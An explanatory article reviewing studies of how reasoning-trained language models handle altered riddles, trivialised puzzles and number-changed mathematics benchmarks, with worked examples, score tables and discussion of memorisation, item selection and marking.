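# Reasoning-trained language models on altered puzzles and variant benchmarks

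## What an altered puzzle tests

An altered puzzle is a near-copy of a well-known riddle or textbook problem, with a small change that makes a different answer correct. Researchers give such puzzles to large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, because these models learn from text in which the original puzzle appears many times, usually with its solution. A model may therefore answer the original correctly by recall, but on the altered puzzle recall produces the familiar answer, which is now wrong. Much of the interest is in reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long solution before answering, giving them ample opportunity to account for the change. Most of the detailed studies date from 2025 and tested models that newer ones have since replaced.

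Two cars set out at the same moment from cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other, one at 60 km/h and the other at 70 km/h. How many hours pass before they meet? The gap closes at 130 km/h, so the answer is 300/130 hours, or about two hours and 18 minutes. If the cars instead drive away from each other and everything else stays the same, they never meet, so the same division is just as easy but no longer answers the question.

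Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, used this pair in a Chinese-language benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with known answers. In Chinese, the change takes a single character. The English wording is ambiguous, because two cars that approach each other from east and west are also, strictly, travelling in opposite directions. So Yan and colleagues wrote a longer English version in which the eastern car drives east and the western car drives west.

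### How a model comes to reason in writing

A language model is first trained to predict text. As it processes an enormous quantity of writing, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To produce text, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats. If a puzzle appears on many websites with the same solution, this training strongly associates the puzzle's wording with that solution.

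Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure used by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model receives a question whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a single numerical answer, and writes a batch of attempts, 16 per question in DeepSeek's case. Each attempt gives the reasoning and then the answer, separated by markers. An attempt earns a reward for a correct final answer and for following this format, and training makes the model more likely to produce text like the better attempts. Nobody grades the reasoning itself. When DeepSeek trained its experimental model R1-Zero this way, the responses grew steadily longer, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and came to include checks, second thoughts and alternative approaches, although no one had supplied examples of these. For R1, DeepSeek added rounds of training on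 written examples, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

A language model that has had training largely of this sort is called a reasoning model, and the text it writes before its final answer is its reasoning trace. Some companies hide the trace or show only a summary, which limits what outsiders can study. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) had to leave OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 out of one analysis because the responses they collected often lacked the full reasoning.

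Many models also have a thinking mode, a setting that turns the long reasoning on or off. This allows a clean comparison of the same model with and without long reasoning, which Yan and colleagues made for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It also means that a model's name alone doesn't show whether a study tested it with long reasoning. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and report that no response came from thinking mode. They switched the mode off for Qwen3.5 because its long responses kept exceeding the hosting service's time limit. Results like these are evidence about current models, but only indirect evidence about trained reasoning.

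### Kinds of change

The practice grew partly out of informal collections of trick prompts, such as *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), which was compiled on GitHub from users' suggestions. The benchmark in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (Williams and Huckle, 2024) includes a category of puzzles that mimic popular ones but differ in some critical respect.

Researchers have since changed known problems in several ways:

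- New numbers, same method. The second car drives at 90 km/h instead of 70, and the two meet after 300/150 = 2 hours.
- A new condition that calls for another method. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a boat that makes 15 km/h in still water spends eight hours going downstream on a 3 km/h current, and the question is how long the way back takes. If the boat sails down, it covers 144 km and needs 12 hours to return; if it drifts down, it covers 24 km and needs two.
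- A condition that makes the problem trivial. A hundred people walk past a hundred closed lockers; the first opens them all, the second closes every second one, the third switches every third one, and so on, which leaves ten open at the end. Malek and colleagues stop after the second person, and the answer is 50.
- A condition that leaves no answer. cpldcpu supplies a 6-litre and a 12-litre jug and asks for exactly 4 litres, when filling and pouring can only ever give multiples of six.
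- An answer-preserving change of wording or format. The blog post *Adding an Spurious Phrase Makes Models Fail 3x More Often* (2025) quotes one that consists of a stray remark after the question: "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."

An altered puzzle can fit more than one category. The puzzle about cars driving apart could count as needing a new method or as having no answer, because no number of hours is correct but "never" is a valid answer.

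An edit matters because of its effect on the solution, which is hard to judge from the edit's size. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) call a change "simple" if the original method still solves the problem and "hard" if it does not, and they kept both kinds of edit as small as they could. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are chosen at random, and the solver must find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and ten sets of three consecutive seats, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. Because order now counts, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible choices. The second presenter can sit in any of ten places, with the other two on either side in two possible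 arrangements, so the answer is 20/720, or 1/36. A solver who takes the new condition to mean only that the three sit in a row will get 1/12 again.

Removing a detail from a puzzle can change its answer just as adding one can. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with no prize behind it, and switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. In Williams and Huckle's version, the host only asks whether the contestant would like door 2 instead of door 1. No door is opened, so the contestant learns nothing and the two doors are equally likely to hide the prize.

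Answer-preserving changes belong in a separate category because they require the opposite response from a model. It has to ignore the cat remark, whereas solving the drifting boat puzzle means letting one odd detail change the whole calculation. A model that ignored every odd detail would do well on the first test and badly on the second, so a good score for robustness to noise doesn't show that a model can handle altered puzzles, and might even suggest that it can't. Changing only the numbers is a weak test for a different reason. Yan and colleagues didn't allow their puzzle-writers to do this because they judged that models already handle it well.

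### The pair and the control

A model's score on the original puzzles alone cannot show whether it recalled the answers or reasoned its way to them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation narrowly, as near-exact retrieval of a token sequence the model has seen before, and notes that a correct answer may reflect such retrieval if the relevant phrasing was in the training text. A score on altered puzzles alone is also ambiguous. A model may fail them because the familiar answer interfered, or because it is bad at that type of problem and would have failed the originals too.

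Fascendini and colleagues paired 30 riddles from the internet with altered versions, changing a few words in each to remove the trick while keeping the structure, phrasing and length. In one original, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the explanation is that Monday comes three days after Friday. They argue that because the two versions share topic, phrasing and format, a difference in accuracy can only come from the change in content.

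An altered puzzle works as a test only if the familiar answer is wrong for it, which can be hard to ensure. Fascendini and colleagues planned to accept one answer per riddle, but found that some altered riddles still allowed an inventive solution and some originals allowed a literal one. They therefore made their main scoring rule accept any answer that logically resolved the problem. Yan and colleagues told their puzzle-writers from the start to avoid ambiguity. One rejected puzzle was how to cut a triangular cake into four pieces, with no restrictions, which has too many right answers. Another was about a running race in space, where no one was supposed to be able to hear the starting gun, but a model's answer might reasonably place the race inside a space station, where the gun would be audible.

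The larger problem with comparing only an original puzzle and its altered version is that the two may differ in difficulty. The altered round-table question is harder than its original, as Huang and colleagues intended, since their hard versions call for more advanced skills. If a model does worse on such versions, part of the drop comes from the harder mathematics, and accuracy alone does not show how much. When a puzzle is trivialised, the altered version is the easier of the two, so added difficulty cannot explain a drop in accuracy. A sceptic could still attribute the drop to an unrelated weakness with the simple problem, in counting or in pairing things off.

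A context-shifted version meets that objection by keeping the logic of the altered puzzle but changing its setting and vocabulary, so that it no longer resembles the original. Malek and colleagues give an example involving chameleons.

In the original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two groups and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two groups either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to become one colour, the other two groups must both reach zero, so the difference between those two must have been a multiple of three at the start. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the chameleons can never all be the same colour.

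The altered puzzle has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon. Every purple chameleon meets a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. The answer is yes, and no one needs the argument about multiples of three. (The edit is only a new number, yet it trivialises the problem.)

In the context-shifted version, there are 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, both decide they were wrong and switch to the third team. Spurs fans pair off with Arsenal fans, and everyone ends up supporting Chelsea.

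Suppose a model wrongly answers "no" to the altered chameleon puzzle. If it also gets the football fans wrong, it may just be unable to see the pairing, and the resemblance to a famous puzzle may have played no part in the error. If it gets the fans right, that explanation is much weaker, because the logic is the same and the football version differs mainly in not resembling the original. One such case proves little, because a model's output is partly random and a yes-or-no question is easy to get right by luck. Malek and colleagues therefore made the comparison on the 64 of their 97 puzzles whose answers were simple enough for a machine to mark.

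The way the items were chosen weakens the control. The people who trivialised the puzzles were told to check that large models still gave the original puzzle's solution, and to try another edit if the models did not. The context-shifted versions had the opposite check: OpenAI's o1 or a Gemini Flash model rewrote each puzzle, tried to answer its own rewrite, and started again if it failed. Selecting altered puzzles that some model got wrong and context-shifted ones that some model got right can widen the gap between the two, most of all for the models that did the filtering. Williams and Huckle likewise kept a question only if at least one of the models they tested failed it. Scores on sets like these are better evidence of whether a failure exists, and which models are more prone to it, than of how often an arbitrary change to an arbitrary puzzle would cause one.

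*Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) instead uses templates to vary a puzzle's story and its logic separately. It starts with logic puzzles such as Muddy Children, in which each child sees the mud on the others' foreheads but must work out from what the others announce whether their own is muddy. In one of the new stories, each gymnast has a list of who else has reached the final. A program fills the old and new stories with identical parameters, so the versions differ only in their wording. The program can also change who sees whom, which makes the logic harder without changing the story, so a familiar story can have unfamiliar logic or a new story familiar logic.

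Gabay and colleagues also object to treating memorisation and reasoning as the only two possibilities. A model may recognise a problem as a variant of a known type and apply the solution for that type, with word-for-word recall as the extreme case. On this view, success with the football fans is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks. The model can solve the puzzle without the chameleons, but it may still be matching it to another template that happens to fit.

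## Accuracy on altered riddles, with and without trained reasoning

### How far accuracy falls

Malek and colleagues tested ten models on 97 well-known puzzles and 97 trivialised versions of them. Every model did better on the originals, although common sense should make the answers to the trivialised versions obvious. Four human annotators marked only the final answers, not the reasoning.

| Model | Long reasoning | Originals (%) | Trivialised (%) | Drop (points) |
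|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | yes | 87.6 | 74.2 | 13.4 |
| o1 | yes | 86.7 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 87.6 | 59.8 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 77.3 | 48.5 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 93.8 | 62.9 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | no | 68.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 63.9 | 27.8 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 78.4 | 38.1 | 40.3 |
| GPT-4o | no | 75.3 | 19.6 | 55.7 |
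| Gemini 1.5 Pro | no | 79.4 | 17.5 | 61.9 |

The last column is a plain subtraction. The drops reported in the paper's text, 9.1 points for o3 and 54 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, do not match its table.

All four reasoning models scored higher than all six other models on the trivialised puzzles. The drop in score from the original puzzles separates the two groups less clearly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran with thinking mode off, dropped slightly less than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it scored 16 points lower on the originals. With only 97 puzzles, chance alone can move a score of 60% by about ten points either way, so it is impossible to rank o1, R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against each other. The 55-point gap between o3 and GPT-4o is far too large to be due to chance.

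Yan and colleagues, at ByteDance, found much larger drops on their Chinese benchmark. Seventeen people collected simple problems, mostly from brain-teaser blogs and children's puzzle sets, and altered them. At least one of six moderators checked each pair of original and altered problems. About half of the 158 text pairs are mathematics, mainly arithmetic, and the rest are other reasoning, such as deduction and finding the best way to do something. Each of 23 models answered every puzzle five times, and GPT-4o marked the answers right or wrong.

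DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% on the originals to 22.7% on the altered puzzles, o1 from 86.1% to 29.9%, and GPT-4o from 72.9% to 21.3%. The average drop was 52 points. Models scored between 35% and 86% on the originals, but between 13% and 30% on the altered puzzles. Models that did better on the originals also tended to do better on the altered puzzles (the correlation was 0.72), but a much higher score on the originals went with only a few extra points on the altered ones. The set includes 32 altered puzzles with no solution, which models hardly ever recognised as unsolvable. Leaving those out would raise o1 only to about 34% and R1 to about 28%.

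Newer models have the problem too. Fascendini and colleagues gave nine models their 30 pairs of riddles, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Accuracy averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered riddles. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 43.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the originals, 97.7%, and the worst on the altered riddles, 34.6%, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%. (These are raw percentages. After adjusting for differences in riddle difficulty, the paper estimates accuracy on the altered riddles at 30.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.) Unlike the models, the 100 adults tested did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right compared with 50.5% of the originals.

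Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the responses in that study, and a human coder who rechecked 240 of them agreed with it closely. The riddles are a bigger weakness. There are only 30 pairs, and asking each question ten times measures a model's consistency without adding variety. Some of the altered riddles are also very open-ended. One asks what has keys and can open locks, and the answer key accepts a locksmith, anyone who has keys, or a keychain.

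### How much of the drop comes from the original

Malek and colleagues read the solutions to the trivialised puzzles and counted those that wrongly carried over an assumption or a step from the original puzzle. This happened in 80 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 97 solutions, 76 of GPT-4o's, 41 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, 38 of o1's and 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Six of o1's 38 contaminated solutions still reached the right answer. Another 22 were wrong and reproduced the original solution almost exactly, which Malek and colleagues call "delirium", and the remaining ten were wrong in some other way. In all three models, roughly four in five wrong solutions to the trivialised puzzles contained material from the original (32 of 39 for o1, 63 of 78 for GPT-4o, and 30 of 36 for Gemini 2.5 Pro). The two reasoning models made about half as many errors as GPT-4o.

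One of the delirious solutions concerns Linda, a character from a well-known psychology experiment. In the original, she is described as a politically active philosophy graduate, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first must be at least as probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In the trivialised version, the description states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. o1 chose the bank teller and explained at length why adding a condition can never make something more likely. Its answer listed the two options of the "classic form" but did not mention that the options it had been given were different.

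On the chameleon puzzle, o1 reached the right answer through unsound reasoning. It worked out the remainders on division by three, as in the original proof, found that they did not rule out an all-maroon island, and concluded that the chameleons could all turn maroon. This does not follow, because an outcome that the remainders allow may still be impossible. o1 never gave the simple pairing argument. The annotators marked only final answers, so they counted this one as correct.

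The context-shifted versions test for interference without interpreting the written solutions. All nine models in this comparison did better on them than on the trivialised puzzles.

| Model | Originals (%) | Trivialised (%) | Context-shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
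| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

The improvement ranges from 5 points for o3 to 19 for GPT-4o. On a set of 64 puzzles, 5 points is about three puzzles, so the result for o3 is weak on its own. The main evidence is that all nine models improved, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they all answered the same puzzles, which were selected in a way that favoured this outcome.

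The table also suggests that resemblance to the famous puzzles does not fully explain the drop in accuracy for every model. GPT-4o lost 25 points between the originals and the trivialised puzzles and regained 19 when the setting changed. o1 lost 27 and regained only nine, even though it had helped to write and pre-test the context-shifted versions. Either some of these supposedly obvious problems were hard for o1 for reasons unrelated to the famous puzzles, or something in the rewriting or marking lowered its score.

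Differences in marking may explain the gap between the two tables. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only six of the 97 originals but about 18 of the 64 drawn from them, so the two sets of scores can't come from the same marking of the same answers. Scores can reasonably be compared along a row of either table, but not between the tables.

Fascendini and colleagues measured how well each model knew each original riddle by giving it the first 40% of the words and asking it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, while Qwen3.5 reproduced only 3%. The closer a model came to reproducing a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. In the statistical model, an increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the original riddle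 and by 0.76 for the altered one.

This is good evidence that memorizing the original riddle lowers accuracy on the altered version, because it compares individual riddles as well as models. But the harm is not inevitable, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized the same number of riddles, yet Claude scored lowest on the altered versions and Gemini scored highest.

### Reasoning models and their counterparts

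Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, took 25 classic puzzles and wrote 149 variants of them, changing conditions or numbers so that each had a new answer. They describe the leading models' accuracy on the originals as close to perfect. On the variants, where three human evaluators marked every answer, o3 got 59.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

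They also paired the models, with one in each pair labelled "thinking" and the other "non-thinking", and counted how often the two agreed. This is the result for o3 and GPT-4o:

| | GPT-4o right | GPT-4o wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 right | 41 | 48 | 89 |
| o3 wrong | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| Total | 44 | 105 | 149 |

o3 solved about twice as many variants as GPT-4o. It solved 41 of the 44 that GPT-4o solved, and another 48 that GPT-4o did not. If the two models were equally good, the 51 variants that only one of them solved should divide about evenly, and a split of 48 to 3 would be almost impossible. However, the largest group is the 57 variants that neither model solved, so o3 still failed on more than half of the variants that GPT-4o got wrong.

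The other pairs are much closer. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 33 variants that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed, and Flash solved 18 that Pro missed. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the split was 37 to 25. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. This calculation overstates the evidence for a difference because it treats the variants as independent, although each puzzle has six on average.

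Each pair compares two different models, not one model with its thinking mode on and off. o3 and GPT-4o differ in age and in much of their training besides the reinforcement learning. Gemini 2.5 Flash has its own thinking mode, so the label "non-thinking" is doubtful.

Some of the answer keys are also open to dispute. In one variant, three ants at the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the solver must give the probability that two of them collide head-on. The expected answer is zero, since they all go clockwise. GPT, Gemini and Claude models answered 3/4, which is right for the original, where each ant chooses its direction at random. The altered sentence makes so little sense that a careful person might also take it for a mistake. In another variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without wetting its fur or using the bridge, and the expected explanation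 is that the dog is bald. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of the more open variants as closed questions, such as whether a frozen river or a bald dog is more likely. Evaluators were told to mark an answer wrong if they were unsure about it, which probably lowered every model's score. Some of the 57 shared failures may be due more to the answer keys than to the models.

Yan and colleagues have the cleaner comparison. Turning on thinking mode raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the original puzzles from 77.3% to 80.0% but lowered its score on the altered ones from 26.8% to 25.1%. Long reasoning raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 73.7% to 81.9% on the originals, but only from 21.4% to 23.8% on the altered puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are also fairly comparable, because DeepSeek built both on the same base model. R1 scored about 15 points higher than V3 on the originals and four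 points higher on the altered puzzles. In all three cases, long reasoning helped more on the originals, whose answers the models were likely to know already.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and its reasoning version, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, are the closest to a matched pair among the models that Malek and colleagues tested. On the 64 puzzles with context-shifted versions, the two scored about the same on the originals, but the reasoning version scored 17 points lower on the trivialised puzzles and 22 points lower on the context-shifted ones. Malek and colleagues write that thinking models did better on the trivialised puzzles and name Flash Thinking as one of these models, but its score on those puzzles was 36%, the second-lowest of the nine models.

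Fascendini and colleagues say that none of their responses came from thinking mode. This is hard to reconcile with their use of Gemini 3.1 Pro, because they kept the default generation settings for every model except Qwen3.5. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro at a low reasoning setting in *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind benchmark of simple tasks, and it still produced an average of 1,219 reasoning tokens per prompt. So Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best on the altered riddles, had probably reasoned at some length before it gave its one-sentence explanation.

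Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 47.0% in the riddle study, which suggests that reasoning may not explain the other model's success. This assumes that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Malek and colleagues class as a thinking model, also reasoned by default in that study.

### Results from late 2026

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, including the leading ones of November 2026, on 544 prompts that most people find easy. The prompts come in families of four, each with an initial prompt and three close variants. The benchmark includes a prompt only if at least one of a panel of models from earlier in the year got it wrong and at least three out of four people solved the initial prompt of its family.

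The best models now answer nearly all of the altered riddles correctly. On single attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%, Gemini 4 Neon 96.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 93.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 91.2%. Two older models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 84.5% and 71.3%. However, both were on the panel of models whose failures were used to choose the prompts, which made the older generation look weaker.

None of the benchmark's 20 categories is for altered puzzles, and well over half of the prompts include an image. Altered riddles appear only in the error analysis. In about 8% of wrong responses, the model either accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle despite a change to its key condition. The 18 models gave 5,552 wrong responses out of 58,752, so roughly 440 responses, less than 1% of the total, had this kind of error.

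That figure shows that models of late 2026 still make the error, but not how often an altered riddle causes it, because Kelly and colleagues do not report how many prompts contained one. Accepting a false premise would also cover other errors, such as describing an event that never happened. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned the labels after reading one wrong response for each prompt a model had failed. When Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the exercise, it assigned the same main cause in 84% of cases.

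Kelly and colleagues count a family of four prompts as reliably solved only if a model answers each prompt correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. By that measure GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%, Claude Fable 5.2 73.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 63.0%. In most of the families that a leading model did not reliably solve, it had trouble with only one prompt, and this was often the same prompt for different models. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on a single variant, which accounted for 78 wrong responses, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. The variants keep the logic of the initial prompt, so these failures are not cases of a model giving a familiar answer that no longer applies. A high average can still hide a wording that almost every model gets wrong.

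### Why the studies disagree about reasoning

The comparisons so far give very different estimates of what trained reasoning adds on altered puzzles:

| Study | Reasoning model | Counterpart | Accuracy on altered puzzles (%) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malek and colleagues | o1 | GPT-4o | 59.8 against 19.6 | +40 |
| Malek and colleagues, 64 puzzles | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36 against 53 | −17 |
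| Yan and colleagues | o1 | GPT-4o | 29.9 against 21.3 | +9 |
| Yan and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 22.7 against 18.7 | +4 |
| Yan and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking on | the same, thinking off | 23.8 against 21.4 | +2 |
| Yan and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | the same, thinking off | 25.1 against 26.8 | −2 |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | o3 | GPT-4o | 59.7 against 29.5 | +30 |
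| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.4 against 48.3 | +10 |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.4 against 46.3 | +8 |

o1 and GPT-4o appear in two of the studies, with a lead of 40 points in one and nine in the other. Both studies used the December 2024 release of o1, and their versions of GPT-4o were only about three months apart. The models can hardly explain the difference, which leaves the puzzles and the marking.

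The unsolvable puzzles in the Chinese benchmark make no difference here. Without them, o1 would score about 34% and GPT-4o about 25%, still nine points apart. The way the puzzles were selected is a likelier cause. Malek and colleagues kept only edits that fooled large models, and the worked example in their instructions to puzzle-writers includes a wrong answer from Gemini. If the writers tested their edits mainly on models without long reasoning, they would have collected puzzles on which such models do especially badly. Consistent with this, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest drop of all. Yan and colleagues' rules for altered puzzles do not require the puzzles to fool a model.

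The type of puzzle may also matter. A solver can answer many trivialised puzzles by carrying out what the text describes, such as opening every locker and then closing every second one. A reasoning model that writes out these steps has a good chance of finding the answer by accident. In the Chinese puzzles, the change may be a single character, and a model that misses it can calculate at length without error and still get the wrong answer.

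A small model's ranking can depend heavily on the choice of puzzles. Qwen 2.5 7B came last of the 23 models in the Chinese benchmark, at 13%. On the variants that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote, a model of the same name and size got 74 out of 149 right, 30 more than GPT-4o. Because rankings can change this much between sets, a lead of eight or ten points on either one is weak evidence that a model is better.

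Malek and colleagues relied on people to mark their main results, but they also tested language models as markers. GPT-4o rejected 78% of o1's correct solutions to the trivialised puzzles and 72% of its own. The paper labels these errors false positives, but the percentages make sense only as shares of the correct solutions, and Malek and colleagues call the automatic marking conservative. Such harsh marking would have reduced scores of 59.8% and 19.6% to about 15% and 5%, narrowing the gap from 40 points to ten.

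Yan and colleagues also used GPT-4o as their marker, but with a different prompt. Malek and colleagues' prompt was unusually strict because they also had GPT-4o check whether the reasoning differed from the reference solution, so their marking error rates do not apply to Yan and colleagues' results. But a marker that rejects many correct answers narrows the score gap between strong and weak models, which may explain part of the narrow range of scores in the Chinese benchmark.

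Reasoning is especially hard to separate from model age in *PHANTOM RECALL*, because the "thinking" model is the newer one in at least two of the three pairs. Models can improve considerably between releases without long reasoning. On the trivialised puzzles of Malek and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 27.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 48.5%, both without thinking mode. That gain of 21 points is more than twice Claude Sonnet 4's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *PHANTOM RECALL*, so reasoning may have contributed nothing to that lead. However, newer models without reasoning still don't reliably solve altered riddles, judging by the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

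Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Long reasoning often raises accuracy on the original puzzles, so a model can gain a little on the altered ones and still show a bigger drop between the two. DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3 on both sets, but its accuracy dropped 64 points from the originals to the altered puzzles, compared with 53 for V3. Reasoning therefore seems harmful when judged by the drop, but slightly helpful when judged by accuracy on the altered puzzles alone. That accuracy is the better guide to whether a user gets a right answer, while the drop is more informative about how far a model's success on famous puzzles can be trusted.

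Comparing a single model with long reasoning on and off avoids most of these complications. In the Chinese benchmark's two such comparisons, reasoning had almost no effect on altered puzzles, but both involved early reasoning models, and every model did badly on the test. Kelly and colleagues found a much larger effect for Gemini 3.6 Flash, a July 2026 model, which got 55.0% of the simple tasks right with no reasoning tokens and 83.8% at its high setting. That score combines any altered riddles with counting objects, naming colours and reading charts, so it is unclear how much of the 29-point gain would hold for altered riddles alone.

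## Variant versions of mathematics benchmarks

There are few altered riddles, and people often have to judge the answers. Mathematics benchmarks offer hundreds of problems whose answers a program can check, and researchers have made variants of many of them. A model may score lower on a variant because it memorised the original answers, because it applied a familiar method that no longer works, because the new version is harder, or because it had trouble reading the text. The explanation depends on the type of change.

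### New numbers, same method

Changing the numbers in a problem should show whether a model can solve it or has only memorised the answer. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues did this with GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. Their benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, uses templates that a program fills with new names and numbers. They reported that models scored lower on the new versions.

The evidence was weaker than it first looked. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeats the experiment with 20 models and finds a small but statistically significant effect in eight. For five of those eight, the effect was not significant under any of four other prompt formats. For a sixth, Phi-3.5-mini, it was significant under only one, with a p-value of 0.0495 against a threshold of 0.05. A non-significant result doesn't prove that a model was unaffected, but a drop that appears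 only under some prompt formats is poor evidence of memorised answers. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which covers 48 models, also warns against treating the models' answers to the same questions in one language as 48 independent observations of how fragile models are in that language.

*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) applied the idea to harder problems from the AMC and the AIME, two American mathematics competitions. In one problem, x and y are positive, y³ = x² and (y − x)² = 4y², and the solver must find x + y. The second equation makes x three times y, so y is 9, x is 27 and the answer is 36. Changing the 4 to a 9 makes x four times y, so y is 16, x is 64 and the answer is 80.

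Yao and colleagues recommend counting a problem as solved only if the model solves every version of it, up to five. This rule lowers the score even of a model that has memorised nothing. If a model has a 90% chance of solving any version, whatever the numbers, its chance of solving five independent versions is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Its score therefore falls from 90% to 59%, although the new numbers made the problems no harder.

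They also report the average over all versions, which is the fairer comparison with the originals. On AIME 2024, some of the results were:

| Model | Originals (%) | New numbers, average (%) | New numbers, all versions solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 40.8 | 40.6 | 23.8 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 51.7 | 50.9 | 29.8 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 34.0 | 22.3 | 12.8 |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 55.6 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
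| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 86.8 | 82.3 | 73.7 |
| o4-mini-high | 91.8 | 89.0 | 78.1 |

Light-R1 lost 17 points under the strict rule but almost nothing on average, so nearly all of its drop comes from the scoring. Oat-Zero lost 12 points on average, which the strict rule does not explain. The strict rule lowers strong models' scores less than the 0.9 example would suggest, because a model tends to solve all versions of one problem and none of another. If o4-mini-high's errors were independent across versions, its average of 89% would give a strict score of about 56%, but its actual strict score is 78%.

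The paper's headline figures are average declines of 47.9% on AMC 2023, 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025 for six small models under the strict rule. The paper presents these figures as evidence about models trained by reinforcement learning, but one of the six is a base model without that training. By average accuracy, the same six models declined by about 15%, 16% and 14%.

The strongest models of mid-2025 lost very little on the AMC, the easier competition. DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini-high and two others solved every original problem and averaged at least 98% with new numbers. On AIME 2025, the same four each lost between six and seven points. The new versions may be slightly harder, for instance because the arithmetic is messier. This is a simpler explanation than memorisation, which would require models from four companies to have memorised nearly the same amount by coincidence.

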